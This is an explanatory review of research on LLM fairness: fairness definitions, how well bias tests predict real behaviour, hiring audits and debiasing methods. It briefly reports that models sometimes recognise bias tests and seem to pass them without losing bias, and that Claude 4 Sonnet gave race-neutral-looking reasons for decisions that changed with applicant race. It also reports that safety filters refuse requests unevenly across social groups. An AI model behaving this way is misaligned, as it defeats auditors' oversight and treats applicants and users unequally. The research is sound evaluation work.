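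The theorem assumes that even the best rule has some loss. Than calls this a mild condition because real data is noisy, and it usually holds for the overall error rate. But it fails for some of the fairness measures that Than says the framework covers. To express equal selection rates, Than assigns a loss to each selection, so a rule that selects nobody has zero loss and the theorem doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply to either error rate in equalized odds taken alone, because a rule that approves everyone, for instance, never wrongly refuses anyone.

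Another theorem covers yes-or-no decisions for which a perfect rule exists but the system must learn it from $n$ examples. Than constructs a worst case by dividing one group into at least $2n$ subgroups and assigning each subgroup's correct answer at random. The system sees examples from at most $n$ subgroups, so it must guess about at least half of them, and its average error rate in that group is at least 25%. Than concludes that no method can consistently avoid unequal performance across groups. However, the theorem only shows that the average ratio between the groups' error rates is at least 1/4, and equal error rates, with a ratio of 1, satisfy that bound.

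The remaining theorem repeats the main result for models that are too limited to represent a good rule for some group. Than suggests that such a limit could explain persistent bias in LLMs, but does not measure whether any LLM has one.

These theorems are a useful warning that requiring equality can make outcomes worse. But they assume a defined measure of harm, so they don't support the claim that fairness is undefined for a general-purpose model. Applying them to the story about a chief executive would first require deciding how to measure the harm in a bad story.

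### Fixing the decision

An employer who uses a model only to rank applicants can still use the older definitions of fairness. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, show how to enforce them even on a model whose inner workings are secret. One of their tasks is to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, with race as the group. They ask the LLM how likely a high income is, and then how likely each race would be if the income were high or low. Without changing the LLM, they feed these probabilities into a small, separate classifier, which they train on labelled examples to be accurate while meeting a chosen definition.

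Xian and colleagues tested this method on five datasets with four definitions of fairness, including equal selection rates and equal error rates. It narrowed the gaps between groups while keeping good accuracy, including with OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o. The labelled examples must include each person's group, but the employer doesn't need to know the group of new applicants. The method also depends on the LLM's predictions of race, which fairness through unawareness would try to prevent by removing the information behind them.

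Anthis and colleagues accept that people can use an LLM this way, but reply that most uses are different. Repairing each task separately would also be hard because there are so many tasks. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) provides some evidence that a single repair can serve several tasks. The researchers trained one model to score the fairness of an LLM's reasoning, and gave more weight to answers with better scores. In several kinds of decision, this reduced the gap in error rates between groups without lowering accuracy. In a task involving online comments and religion, the gap started at more than 60 percentage points and fell by more than ten, so it may well have remained large. All these tasks had known correct answers, unlike writing a story.

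### Defining fairness for generated text

The most general attempt to extend the old definitions to generated text comes from Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*. They adapt a principle from political philosophy called *fair equality of chances*. It requires a tester to specify the harm or benefit at stake, the morally arbitrary factors that should not affect it, and the morally decisive factors that may. A system $h$ is fair if

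$$F^h(b \mid s, d) = F^h(b \mid s', d)$$

for every level $d$ of the decisive factors and any two values $s$ and $s'$ of the arbitrary ones. Here $F^h$ is the distribution of the harm or benefit $b$. In other words, people who are alike in the ways that matter should have the same prospects. If the benefit is an interview and the decisive factor is being qualified, this is the formula for equal error rates. Without a decisive factor, it becomes the formula for equal selection rates.

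Truong and colleagues used the principle to examine three common tests for stereotypes in generated text. One test can compare the emotional tone of stories about a janitor and an office worker. It treats occupation as morally arbitrary and allows for no decisive factors, so a gloomier story about the janitor counts against the model, even though the difference in tone might reflect real differences in pay, hours and working conditions. The framework makes this assumption explicit, but Truong and colleagues say it does not settle moral disagreements about which factors should count. For the story about a chief executive, someone would still have to decide whether a historical setting justifies making the character a man.

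*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) presents a method that lets the user make such choices. In its example, an analyst testing an employment service asks for a story about a 40-year-old woman, including her education, employment and salary. The analyst doesn't want her sex to affect her job or salary directly, but accepts differences that arise through education. The method takes population data from a US census survey and a diagram of what causes what, removes the effects the analyst has rejected, and guides the LLM to write a story with the resulting facts. Making the results equal for men and women would also erase the differences the analyst wanted to keep.

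The story now has a workable definition of fairness for its facts, but the definition depends on a chosen population, a causal diagram that may be wrong, and a user who knows which effects to remove. It does not cover tone or characterisation. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) gets closer to these by comparing the claims in long answers written for different groups and checking whether answers differ more between groups than within them. A difference found this way could still be justified, as it would be in medical advice.

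### How much of the argument survives

The word "impossibility" is too strong for most of what Anthis and colleagues show, because the contradictions arise when one fixed rule or representation has to serve every purpose. A doctor who also sits on a hiring committee can consider sex when treating patients and ignore it when choosing staff, and it is logically possible for a model to do the same. Anthis and colleagues suggest that models may eventually be able to follow a general instruction to apply the right standard in each context. They also acknowledge that new definitions designed for general-purpose systems could avoid these problems.

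Their argument does hold against certifying a model as fair in general, because the certificate would have to cover populations, uses and groups that nobody has listed, and no existing definition applies to all of them. But an employer could obtain a certificate for a specified use even if, as Resnik (2025) argues in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, harmful bias is inevitable in LLMs as developers now design them. The employer's definition concerns only who gets an interview, and a separate classifier can correct the selection rates without changing the model.

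Raman and colleagues similarly conclude that fairness emerges from how people use a model and is not a property of the model itself. They therefore want regulators to require companies to evaluate their systems and disclose how people use them, instead of requiring particular outcomes. Their proposal is most practical when a company has chosen a specific use. When people bring their own requests to a public chatbot, often nobody has decided in advance what the task is, who it affects or which differences would be justified.

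## Do bias tests predict how a model behaves in use?

When Obermeyer and colleagues tested the health-care algorithm, they examined the same scores that hospitals used to choose patients. Testers of foundation models seldom see the model in use, so they test it on a substitute for real tasks, such as a set of multiple-choice questions, and assume that it will behave the same way in use. Researchers began checking this assumption before chatbots became common, and it is often wrong.

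### Scores taken inside the model

Older language systems represented each word by a *word embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. Researchers could look for bias in these numbers without building a working system. The usual method was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which imitates a psychological test of people's unconscious associations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an embedding links careers with men and families with women. For each career or family word $w$, the researcher computes

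$$s(w) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w,b),$$

where $A$ is a list of male words, $B$ is a list of female words, and the cosine measures how similar two embeddings are, from −1 to 1. If $s$ averages 0.10 for career words and −0.05 for family words, the gap is 0.15. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of $s$ across all the words gives the final score.

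Debiasing researchers assumed that lowering such a score would make any system built on the embedding fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues knew of no study that had confirmed this, so they tested it in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020). They trained embeddings with word2vec and fastText, making them more or less biased either by removing up to 5% of the training text or by moving the finished embeddings closer together or further apart. They built a system with each version and measured how much its performance differed between groups. Some systems worked out whom a pronoun refers to, for example whether "she" is the nurse or the farmer in a sentence that mentions both. Others detected hate speech in tweets.

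Across hundreds of trained models, no relationship between the internal score and the system's bias held in every setting. In the pronoun task, the two were moderately positively correlated with word2vec but not with fastText. In English hate-speech detection, there was no overall correlation. Even before any adjustment, detectors trained on the same tweets had opposite biases. Precision (the share of flagged posts that really were hateful) was 10 points higher for hate aimed at men than for hate aimed at women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec.

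Part of the problem was that the two measurements often concerned different biases. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, noted that one of the internal tests compared mathematics with the arts, while the pronoun task was about occupations. They repeated the experiment with word lists drawn from each application's test data. The internal score then correlated moderately to highly with bias in the pronoun task, but little or not at all with bias in hate-speech detection.

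This kind of agreement is easily lost. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), an internal measure tracked bias in applications when both used the same dataset, but it explained only 2.5% of the variation in that bias when they used different ones. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) covers 19 language models and reports no reliable link between the two, even after correcting for such mismatches.

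### Measuring the same thing twice

Newer evidence for a link comes from studies that keep the two measurements as similar as possible. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) used the same measure at both stages. Each test sentence mentions two occupations and a pronoun, and the model has to pick the occupation the pronoun refers to. An occupation's bias is the rate at which the model picks it when the pronoun is male, minus the rate when the pronoun is female. If a model picks the engineer 70% of the time for "he" and 40% for "she", the bias is 30 points. The team first measured the model's preference from the probabilities it assigned to each answer, then asked the question as a multiple-choice prompt and scored the written reply.

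Across 40 occupations, the two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94 in all four models, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters. On a separate question-answering test, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age bias but as low as 0.42 for nationality bias.

A high correlation means that the same occupations stayed at the male and female ends of the scale. The amount of bias could still change, and in the largest model, Llama 3 70B, average bias fell from 22 points to 10 with a simple prompt. Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about cause. They used the same sentences at both stages, so they showed that a preference persists when the format changes, but not that it predicts what the model will do in a different task, such as writing a reference letter.

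Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, offer a successor to WEAT for models that generate text, the Relative Probability Association Metric. They give the model an opening such as "These words are associated: man and", and read off its raw score $z$ for each possible next word. They then compare only the words on a chosen list $C$, such as terms from mathematics and the arts:

$$p(v,t) = \frac{e^{z(v,t)}}{\sum_{u \in C} e^{z(u,t)}}.$$

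Here $t$ is the word in the opening ("man") and $v$ is a word on the list. The formula measures how strongly the model links "man" with "algebra" compared with "poetry" and the other words on the list.

The metric reproduced all ten human associations in the original WEAT, including several about race, gender and age. Hodel and colleagues also compared it with what models write. When a chatbot version of Mistral-7B rated the pleasantness of 398 words, its ratings correlated with the metric at 0.73. They conclude that measurements inside a model can predict biased behaviour. However, most of the words rated had nothing to do with social groups, and the other comparisons with model output used film reviews. It is still unclear whether the metric predicts how a model treats people. The metric also requires the model's raw scores, which some developers do not release.

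Two bias measures can disagree even when they cover the same stereotypes. Felkner, Lim and May (2025), in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, tested a list of stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people in two ways. Their probability measure compares the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence about a minority and to the same sentence about the majority. Their implication measure checks, for example, how strongly a model treats "Riley is nonbinary" as implying "Riley is just confused". Both give the percentage of cases in which the model favours the stereotype, so 50 is neutral.

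Debiasing one of the models, RoBERTa Base, with tweets from the community lowered its probability score from 69 to 54, while its implication score rose from 73 to 78. A developer who checked only the probabilities would have concluded that the debiasing worked. However, the models were small and old, and Felkner and colleagues had to train each one for the implication task after debiasing it, which may have undone some of the debiasing.

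### From quizzes to stories

Testers can score a model's answers without examining its internals, but those answers may not match its behaviour elsewhere. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three short tests of gender and occupation with three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, describing imaginary users, and writing exercises for people learning English. The model that looked least biased on the short tests was also the least biased on the realistic tasks only as often as a randomly chosen model would be. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) turned the multiple-choice questions of BBQ, a popular bias test, into story openings for a model to continue. The stories and the multiple-choice answers gave inconsistent results.

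Accuracy on the bias test BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, according to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026). Desai, Truong and colleagues ranked 53 models on 56 tests and found that the ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. One likely reason is that answering a BBQ question correctly requires reading a short passage and working out whether it settles the question. A developer might therefore raise the score by improving a model's reasoning without reducing its stereotyping.

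Desai and colleagues also found that tests of the same safety property often ranked the models differently. They acknowledge that the tests may reflect different but legitimate ideas of bias, so the disagreement does not prove that any one test is faulty.

Results also depend on how a tester signals a person's group. Many paired tests use names. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared names with dialect, an earlier conversation with a user from the group, and an explicit label. They used requests for advice in which race should make no difference, such as whether to see a doctor about unexplained weight loss or whether an employer is breaking the law. They created 14.8 million prompts for three models, including GPT-5.2.

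A signal's effect on a prompt was measured by how far it moved the answer from the one the model gave without it. Different lists of names for the same group had almost identical effects, with a correlation of 0.99. The effects of dialect had an average correlation of only 0.49 with those of the other signals. The choice of signal mattered more than the race it stood for. The effects of the same type of signal had a correlation of 0.98 between Black and White users, compared with 0.66 between different types of signal for the same group.

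The measured bias also depended on how the user's race was signalled. With names and earlier conversations, Black and White users received nearly equal answers on average. Dialect and explicit labels often produced gaps, and in legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals favoured Black users and others White users. Dialect changes the wording of a request, so some of its effect may have nothing to do with race. But people do write to chatbots in dialect, and an audit that relies on names would miss differences in the answers they get.

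### One model, opposite verdicts

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) show in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that whether a model is judged biased can depend on the test. They tested a single open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in different ways. The people in their prompts were Christian men, Christian women, Muslim men and Muslim women, each of whom was a chief executive, nurse, engineer or teacher.

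Each prompt asked the model to describe a job applicant, continue a story, list the main points of a workplace incident, or write a human-resources memo. Vladimirova and colleagues worded each prompt in five ways and ran each version with two randomness settings and five random seeds, which produced 3,200 texts. Software then searched the texts for words on a list of stereotypes. The researchers' rule flags the model if more than 5% of the texts about any group contain such a word.

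| Prompt family | Highest rate in any group | Groups above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a job applicant | 6.5% | At least one |
| Continuation of a story | 23% | All four |
| Points about a workplace incident | 13% | At least one |
| Human-resources memo | 4% | None |

An auditor who tested the model only on stories would report a problem with every group, while one who tested it only on memos would report no problem at all. Both would have applied the rule properly and reported accurate rates for the texts they examined, so their results would conflict only if presented as facts about the model in general. The story result matters to a publisher of children's stories, and the memo result to an employer who uses the model to draft memos.

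A third auditor might have pooled all the texts and compared the groups, as the usual definitions of group fairness require. In the pooled texts, the four groups looked nearly the same, differing by at most six percentage points on any measure. The 5% rule instead limits how often stereotypes appear, so it can flag a model that treats every group equally badly.

Some of the variation is probably chance. The design gives 200 texts for each group in each family, so the 5% line is 10 texts. The highest rate is 8 texts for memos and 13 for job applicants, a small enough difference that another run might reverse it. When Vladimirova and colleagues changed only the random seed, the highest rate ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%. The 23% for stories, or 46 texts, is too far above the line to dismiss as chance. However, a list of words is a crude detector and may count a story in which a character challenges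 a stereotype.

Vladimirova and colleagues propose that every claim about a generative model's fairness come with a *Fairness Card*. The card would list the version tested, its intended use, the harms and groups considered, the prompts and settings, the scoring method and pass mark, how refusals were treated, any repairs, and plans for monitoring after release. Academic papers could use a shorter card. Companies would also have to describe the filters and hidden instructions around their models, since these affect what users receive.

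A card would have shown readers why the story audit and the memo audit disagreed. It wouldn't have settled which prompts to use, and a company could still choose the prompt family that makes its model look best. Vladimirova and colleagues accept this, and say that cards standardise disclosure, not fairness. Their experiment on one small model is not enough to support their broader argument that poor evaluation is the main reason unfairness persists in generative models. They say their case would be weaker if large studies found that verdicts stayed the same across prompts, settings and scoring methods. The results from Tonneau and colleagues suggest that verdicts vary.

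### What disappears with the refusals

Many auditors discard a model's refusals as missing data, because a refusal contains no text to score for stereotypes. Suppose two groups each send a model 100 requests. The model answers every request from group A and 60 from group B, and 5% of the answers to each group contain a stereotype. An auditor who drops the refusals will report that the model treats the groups equally, even though it refused 40 requests from group B.

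Vladimirova and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Khorramrouz and Levy, which found that language models' safety filters refused requests at different rates depending on the gender, nationality, religion or sexual orientation involved. In Vladimirova and colleagues' own experiment, refusals hardly mattered because the model refused at most about one in 800 requests for any group. A different model, or the same model behind a company's filter, could behave quite differently. Discarding refusals also creates a bad incentive, because a developer can lower the rate of stereotyped answers by making the model refuse more requests about the groups concerned.

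### When the test creates the bias

Some tests produce a bias that the model doesn't otherwise show. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, which differed only in a section on community work and interests. The section suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, or gave no hint of one. Nine open-weight models then made 41,717 paired comparisons between résumés with the same qualifications.

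When Chen and Xiao made the models choose a winner, résumés from other backgrounds were selected at 39% of the rate of the Anglo résumés they were compared with, less than half of what the 80% rule requires. The disparity disappeared when they allowed ties, and seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time.

When these models had to choose between equal candidates, they overwhelmingly picked whichever résumé came first. They also tended to prefer a résumé with the extra section to the same résumé without it, whatever background the section suggested, and this preference was strongest when it suggested none. When a model must pick one candidate, a very slight preference can have a large effect. If one group wins 72 of every 100 contests and the other wins 28, the ratio is 0.39, even if the model rates the candidates almost equally. When Chen and Xiao asked for scores out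 of 100 instead, they put any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates below 0.13 points.

On a separate task, the models identified the applicants' intended backgrounds 76% of the time, although the résumés listed no language other than English. Here again, an association inside a model was a poor predictor of its decisions.

Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious, which is right if the employer's system can report a tie, but many systems can't. The forced choice is the realistic test for an employer with five interview slots, because that employer needs a ranking. If its system breaks ties the same way each time, some candidates will lose interviews because of a trivial preference.

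Allowing ties doesn't always remove the disparity either. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave nine models pairs of equally qualified candidates, some with awards or memberships that revealed their race and gender. When the models had to pick someone, most chose White men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference. When they could decline to choose, they still picked women more often than men and Black candidates more often than White ones.

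A model that often declares ties can also seem fair while judging candidates poorly. For software jobs, Llama 3.3 70B declared a tie between equal candidates 96% of the time. But when one candidate had a single additional relevant qualification, it picked that person only about half the time, and nearly all its errors were ties. A bias test that checks only whether a model ignores irrelevant details could give a perfect score to a model that never chooses. Castleman and colleagues therefore also test whether the model responds to relevant details.

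### A reversal in hiring decisions

Presenting applicants one at a time avoids the problem of ties between them. Gao, Jiang and Yan did this in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (June 2026), with a method economists use to detect discrimination by employers. They took 6,006 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They showed each applicant separately to fourteen models from eight companies and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

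The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names. It gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, choosing the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. Across all pairs, that is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. In the human field experiment that Gao and colleagues imitated, large US companies favoured White names by 1.6 points.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by margins ranging from 0.61 points for GPT-4o-mini to 3.01 for Llama 3.1 8B. Two more also favoured Black names, but given the number of models tested, those gaps could be due to chance. The other four showed no significant gap. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku.

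Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. The finding that newer models don't favour White names is well supported, since it holds across many companies and agrees with Castleman and colleagues. The evidence that 2023 models generally favoured White applicants is weaker, because it comes only from GPT-3.5-turbo. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in post-training caused the shift, but they didn't test this. OpenAI's models went from favouring White names to favouring Black names to showing no significant gap, so an audit of one version may not apply to the next.

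Their audit used names as the only signal of race, but Tonneau and colleagues found that other signals can produce different gaps. The audit also gave every model the same short instruction, whereas an employer might add company details or ask for reasons. Prompts that remove bias in a simple test can fail in a more realistic hiring task. The audit precisely measures how models respond to names under one set of conditions, but an employer's own system may behave differently.

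### Leaked questions and recognisable tests

A held-out test set is useful only if the model hasn't trained on it, but web-scale training data can contain test questions, as GPT-3's did. This can also happen with popular bias tests. Sivakumar and colleagues used pronoun sentences from 2018 in their 2025 work, and BBQ dates from 2022. Anyone can download both. A model that has learned the expected answers may score well without being any fairer in use.

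Castleman and colleagues tried to avoid this by making a new test. They collected 186 current job advertisements, had two language models write résumés that met each job's requirements, and then added or removed qualifications so that they knew which candidate was better. Testers can repeat this with new advertisements if the old ones might have leaked. However, résumés written by a model may differ from those people write. On real résumés from an online forum, the tested models picked the better candidate 9 percentage points less often on average. The study doesn't measure how much leaked questions inflate scores on older bias tests.

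Testers also assume that a model will respond to a test as it would to any other request. A loan-scoring system receives the same columns of figures in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. A chatbot receives the full wording of the prompt, and a question that pairs a social group with a stereotype looks like a bias test. Chatbots have sometimes written during a test that it appears to be one.

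Models respond differently to obvious and less obvious questions about bias. Hodel and colleagues note that recent models may refuse prompts with blatant stereotypes. They give an example in which the chatbot version of Mistral-7B appears free of gender bias on one prompt but shows it on another. High scores on popular bias tests also did not carry over to Wang and colleagues' new questions. These results fit the idea that models learn how to answer bias questions without losing the underlying bias, but they don't prove that the models recognised a test.

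The hiring audits can't establish whether bias tests predict how a model behaves in use. Chen and Xiao showed models two almost identical résumés side by side, which a real recruiter would rarely see. Gao and colleagues showed one applicant at a time, which looks more natural, but they accepted only one-word answers and switched off the hidden reasoning of the GPT-5 models, so the output could not have included any suspicion that an applicant was invented.

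An employer can reduce both risks by testing with its own unpublished job descriptions, which Castleman and colleagues' method allows, and by processing the test applications with the same system and instructions as real ones. The model is then less likely to have trained on the material, and there are fewer clues that the applicants are invented.

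## Do debiasing methods remove bias from a large model?

There are many methods for removing bias from a model. In 2022, Parraga and colleagues surveyed 95 for vision and language models alone. New methods usually come with evidence that they lower some bias score. But the bias may remain in a form the score doesn't measure, or the score may have fallen because the model has become worse at everything.

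### Debiased words that kept their gender

In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues published an influential early method for debiasing word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. They subtracted the list for "she" from the list for "he" to get a *gender direction*, and measured a word's bias by its position along that direction. They then set the position to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition, which changed "nurse" but not "mother". In 2018, another team trained new embeddings that concentrated gender in the last number of each list, so that users could leave that number out.

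Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether debiasing had removed gender information from word embeddings. They took the 5,000 words with the strongest original bias, half male-leaning and half female-leaning. They trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart using the debiased embeddings of 1,000 of these words, then tested it on the other 4,000. Guessing would be right half the time. The classifier was right 88.9% of the time with the 2016 method and 96.5% with the 2018 method, compared with more than 98% before debiasing.

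Gender information remained because both methods changed how words relate to "he" and "she" but barely changed how they relate to one another. After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg warn that a system for sorting résumés could therefore still learn to favour men by favouring words similar to those on men's past résumés. They didn't build such a system, so their results show that one could still learn the bias, but not how much harm it would do.

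### Better scores from worse models

Researchers next adapted debiasing to language models, which represent whole sentences. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, compared five techniques on four models. One of their tests, StereoSet, counts how often a model prefers a stereotyped version of a sentence to one that contradicts the stereotype, so 50% is neutral. They also measured *perplexity*, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. These are their results for gender bias in GPT-2:

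| Technique | What it does | Stereotype score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.7% | 30.2 |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | Trains the model further on text in which words such as "he" and "she" are swapped | 64.0% | 35.3 |
| Dropout | Trains the model further while randomly switching off more of the network than usual | 63.4% | 37.4 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | Trains a classifier to detect gender inside the model, removes the information it used, and repeats | 60.2% | 42.5 |
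| Self-Debias | Prompts the model for biased text, then makes the words it favoured less likely | 60.8% | 31.9 |
| SentenceDebias | Finds the directions that separate male and female versions of sentences, and subtracts them | 56.1% | 65.5 |

SentenceDebias lowered the stereotype score most, but it more than doubled the model's perplexity. A model that chose its answers at random would get a perfect score of 50%, so some of the improvement may reflect damage to the model. Most of the techniques made the models worse at predicting text, and Meade and colleagues conclude that this makes it hard to tell whether the debiasing worked.

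Self-Debias was the most reliable technique. It lowered the stereotype scores of both GPT-2 and BERT for gender, race and religion, with a fairly small increase in perplexity. However, it changes only the text a model produces, so it can't help a system built on the model's internal representations. The other techniques were less consistent for race and religion than for gender. A second test has only 105 examples about religion. On those, SentenceDebias lowered the share in which GPT-2 favored the stereotype from 62.9% to 35.2%, well below the neutral 50%.

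### Asking the model to be fair

Chatbots follow instructions, so an employer can tell one not to discriminate. This requires no training and no access to the model's internals, and earlier researchers found that it worked well in simple tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether it would still work with the kind of prompt an employer might write.

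They took real résumés from a set of 120 in information technology and varied the names and pronouns, so that the same résumé seemed to come from people of different race and gender. They then asked each model to answer "yes" or "no" to an interview. Three of the models were commercial: GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other four were open-weight: Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B, Gemma-3 27B and Mistral Small 24B. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions:

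- a short reminder that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal
- an emphatic warning that demographic characteristics must not influence the decision, either against historically disadvantaged groups or in their favour
- a request to check for hidden assumptions, such as an unnecessary job requirement that might exclude some groups
- a long statement about equal opportunity, which warns that favouring candidates by race in either direction replaces one bias with another.

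The instructions seemed to work with simple prompts. Averaged over the four instructions, the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates was below 2 percentage points in all seven models, although GPT-4o favoured women by nearly 4 points.

Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. With Meta's description, the race gap, averaged over four instructions, ranged from 2.1 points in Gemma-2 27B to 11.6 in Mistral Small 24B. The commercial models had gaps of 6.6 to 8.9 points. With one of the instructions alone, the gap reached almost 15 points.

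These gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and, with rare and tiny exceptions, women over men. In Gao and colleagues' hiring audit of 14 models, the significant gaps in newer models were in the same direction. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) also cites an audit of 22 models, nearly all of which favoured women.

Karvonen and Marks suspected that language about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but gaps of similar size remained when they deleted it. The cause is still unclear. The models were also not simply over-applying the instructions, because two of the four instructions explicitly forbid favouring disadvantaged groups. Mistral Small 24B still favoured Black candidates by 13 points when given the long statement about equal opportunity.

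### Neutral reasons for unequal decisions

The race gaps shrank when the commercial models had to write one or two sentences of reasoning before answering. Karvonen and Marks describe the result as no measurable bias, but in their figures GPT-4o still favoured Black candidates by nearly 4 points on average. The gaps grew to between about 5 and 8 points when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

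Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasons for words about race and gender and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of either. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which can reason at length before answering. It changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, but never mentioned the difference in its reasoning.

In one case, Claude received the same résumé under the names "Tamika Williams" and "Todd Baker". It recommended interviewing Williams, reasoning that her government and military skills would transfer to a private company. It rejected Baker partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military. Either explanation would look reasonable on its own, so a recruiter would have to compare paired applications to find the bias.

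Removing names from résumés doesn't prevent racial bias, because models can infer race from other details. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni technology network to anonymised résumés. Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, indicated Black candidates, and Georgetown University and Emory University indicated White ones. The open-weight models favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates by 2 to 8 points on average. A college also signals prestige and location, so race may not explain the whole gap.

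### Instructions that backfire

Other experiments confirm that anti-bias instructions are unreliable. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) asked two small models to accept or reject fictional university applicants whose names suggested their race. They scored bias by how much decisions varied between races for the same qualifications, from 0 (no variation) to 50. A plain instruction not to discriminate raised Gemma 2B's score from 13.5 to 19.6. Another instruction lowered it to zero, but only because the model then rejected everyone. Several instructions made Llama 3.2 3B accept nearly everyone.

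A debiasing instruction can distort individual decisions even when it makes groups more equal. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested two models on 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. Without a debiasing instruction, adding race and gender changed the log-odds of a "yes" by an average of 1.34 in Qwen2.5-7B and 3.85 in GPT-4.1.

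Telling the models not to discriminate partly reduced the differences between groups. But it also moved their answers further from those they gave when they weren't told the person's race and gender, by 2.48 in Qwen and 4.85 in GPT-4.1. Asking the models to answer as if they hadn't been told moved the answers even further, by 5.46 and 9.24. In one scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 went from favouring men to favouring women.

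Christian and Mazor propose letting the model send a redacted version of the question to a fresh copy of itself. The copy never receives the removed details, so they can't affect its answer. But when told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy only 24% of the time, and a third of those requests still contained gendered pronouns. An employer could use ordinary software to do the redacting, but the software would also have to handle clues to race and gender, such as college names.

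Some prompts reduce bias substantially. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tests whether models apply stereotypes when a person's group is only implied. Across 11 models, a safety instruction cut this bias by 59% on average, though unevenly. Adding worked examples nearly eliminated it for gender and religion but had little effect on stereotypes about caste. However, these results come from quiz questions and may not hold in realistic use. Karvonen and Marks found little racial bias until they made their prompts more realistic.

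In the pronoun test that Sivakumar and colleagues used, an anti-bias instruction lowered the average bias of Llama 3 8B only from 27.8 to 25.8 points. Telling the model the opposite of each stereotype, for example that most flutists are men, lowered it to 9.3. But this method also partly reversed the model's biases, and it requires someone to know every relevant stereotype in advance. None of the prompting methods they tried worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

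### Moving race to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing what happens inside the model. As a model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers called an *activation*. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in these lists, as gender did in word embeddings. The repair uses those directions to make the model treat every applicant as halfway between two groups:

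1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about Black and White people, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and adjust for how much each number normally varies. The result is the race direction.
3. Find each group's average position along this direction, and take the midpoint.
4. While the model reads a real résumé, move every activation's position along the direction to the midpoint, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

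The repair does the same for gender, and it works at every token and in every layer. If $v$ is an activation, $u$ the direction (scaled to length 1) and $b$ the midpoint, the edited activation for one attribute is

$$v' = v - (\langle v,u\rangle - b)\,u,$$

where $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the activation's position along the direction. Suppose the average position is 2.0 for one group and −1.0 for the other, so the midpoint is 0.5. An activation at 1.7 moves down by 1.2 to 0.5, and one at −0.8 moves up by 1.3 to the same place. The next layer can then no longer distinguish the two applicants by their position along this direction.

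Using the midpoint matters because setting the position to zero severely damaged the Gemma-3 models in early trials. Unlike filtering the training data, the repair doesn't require retraining the model.

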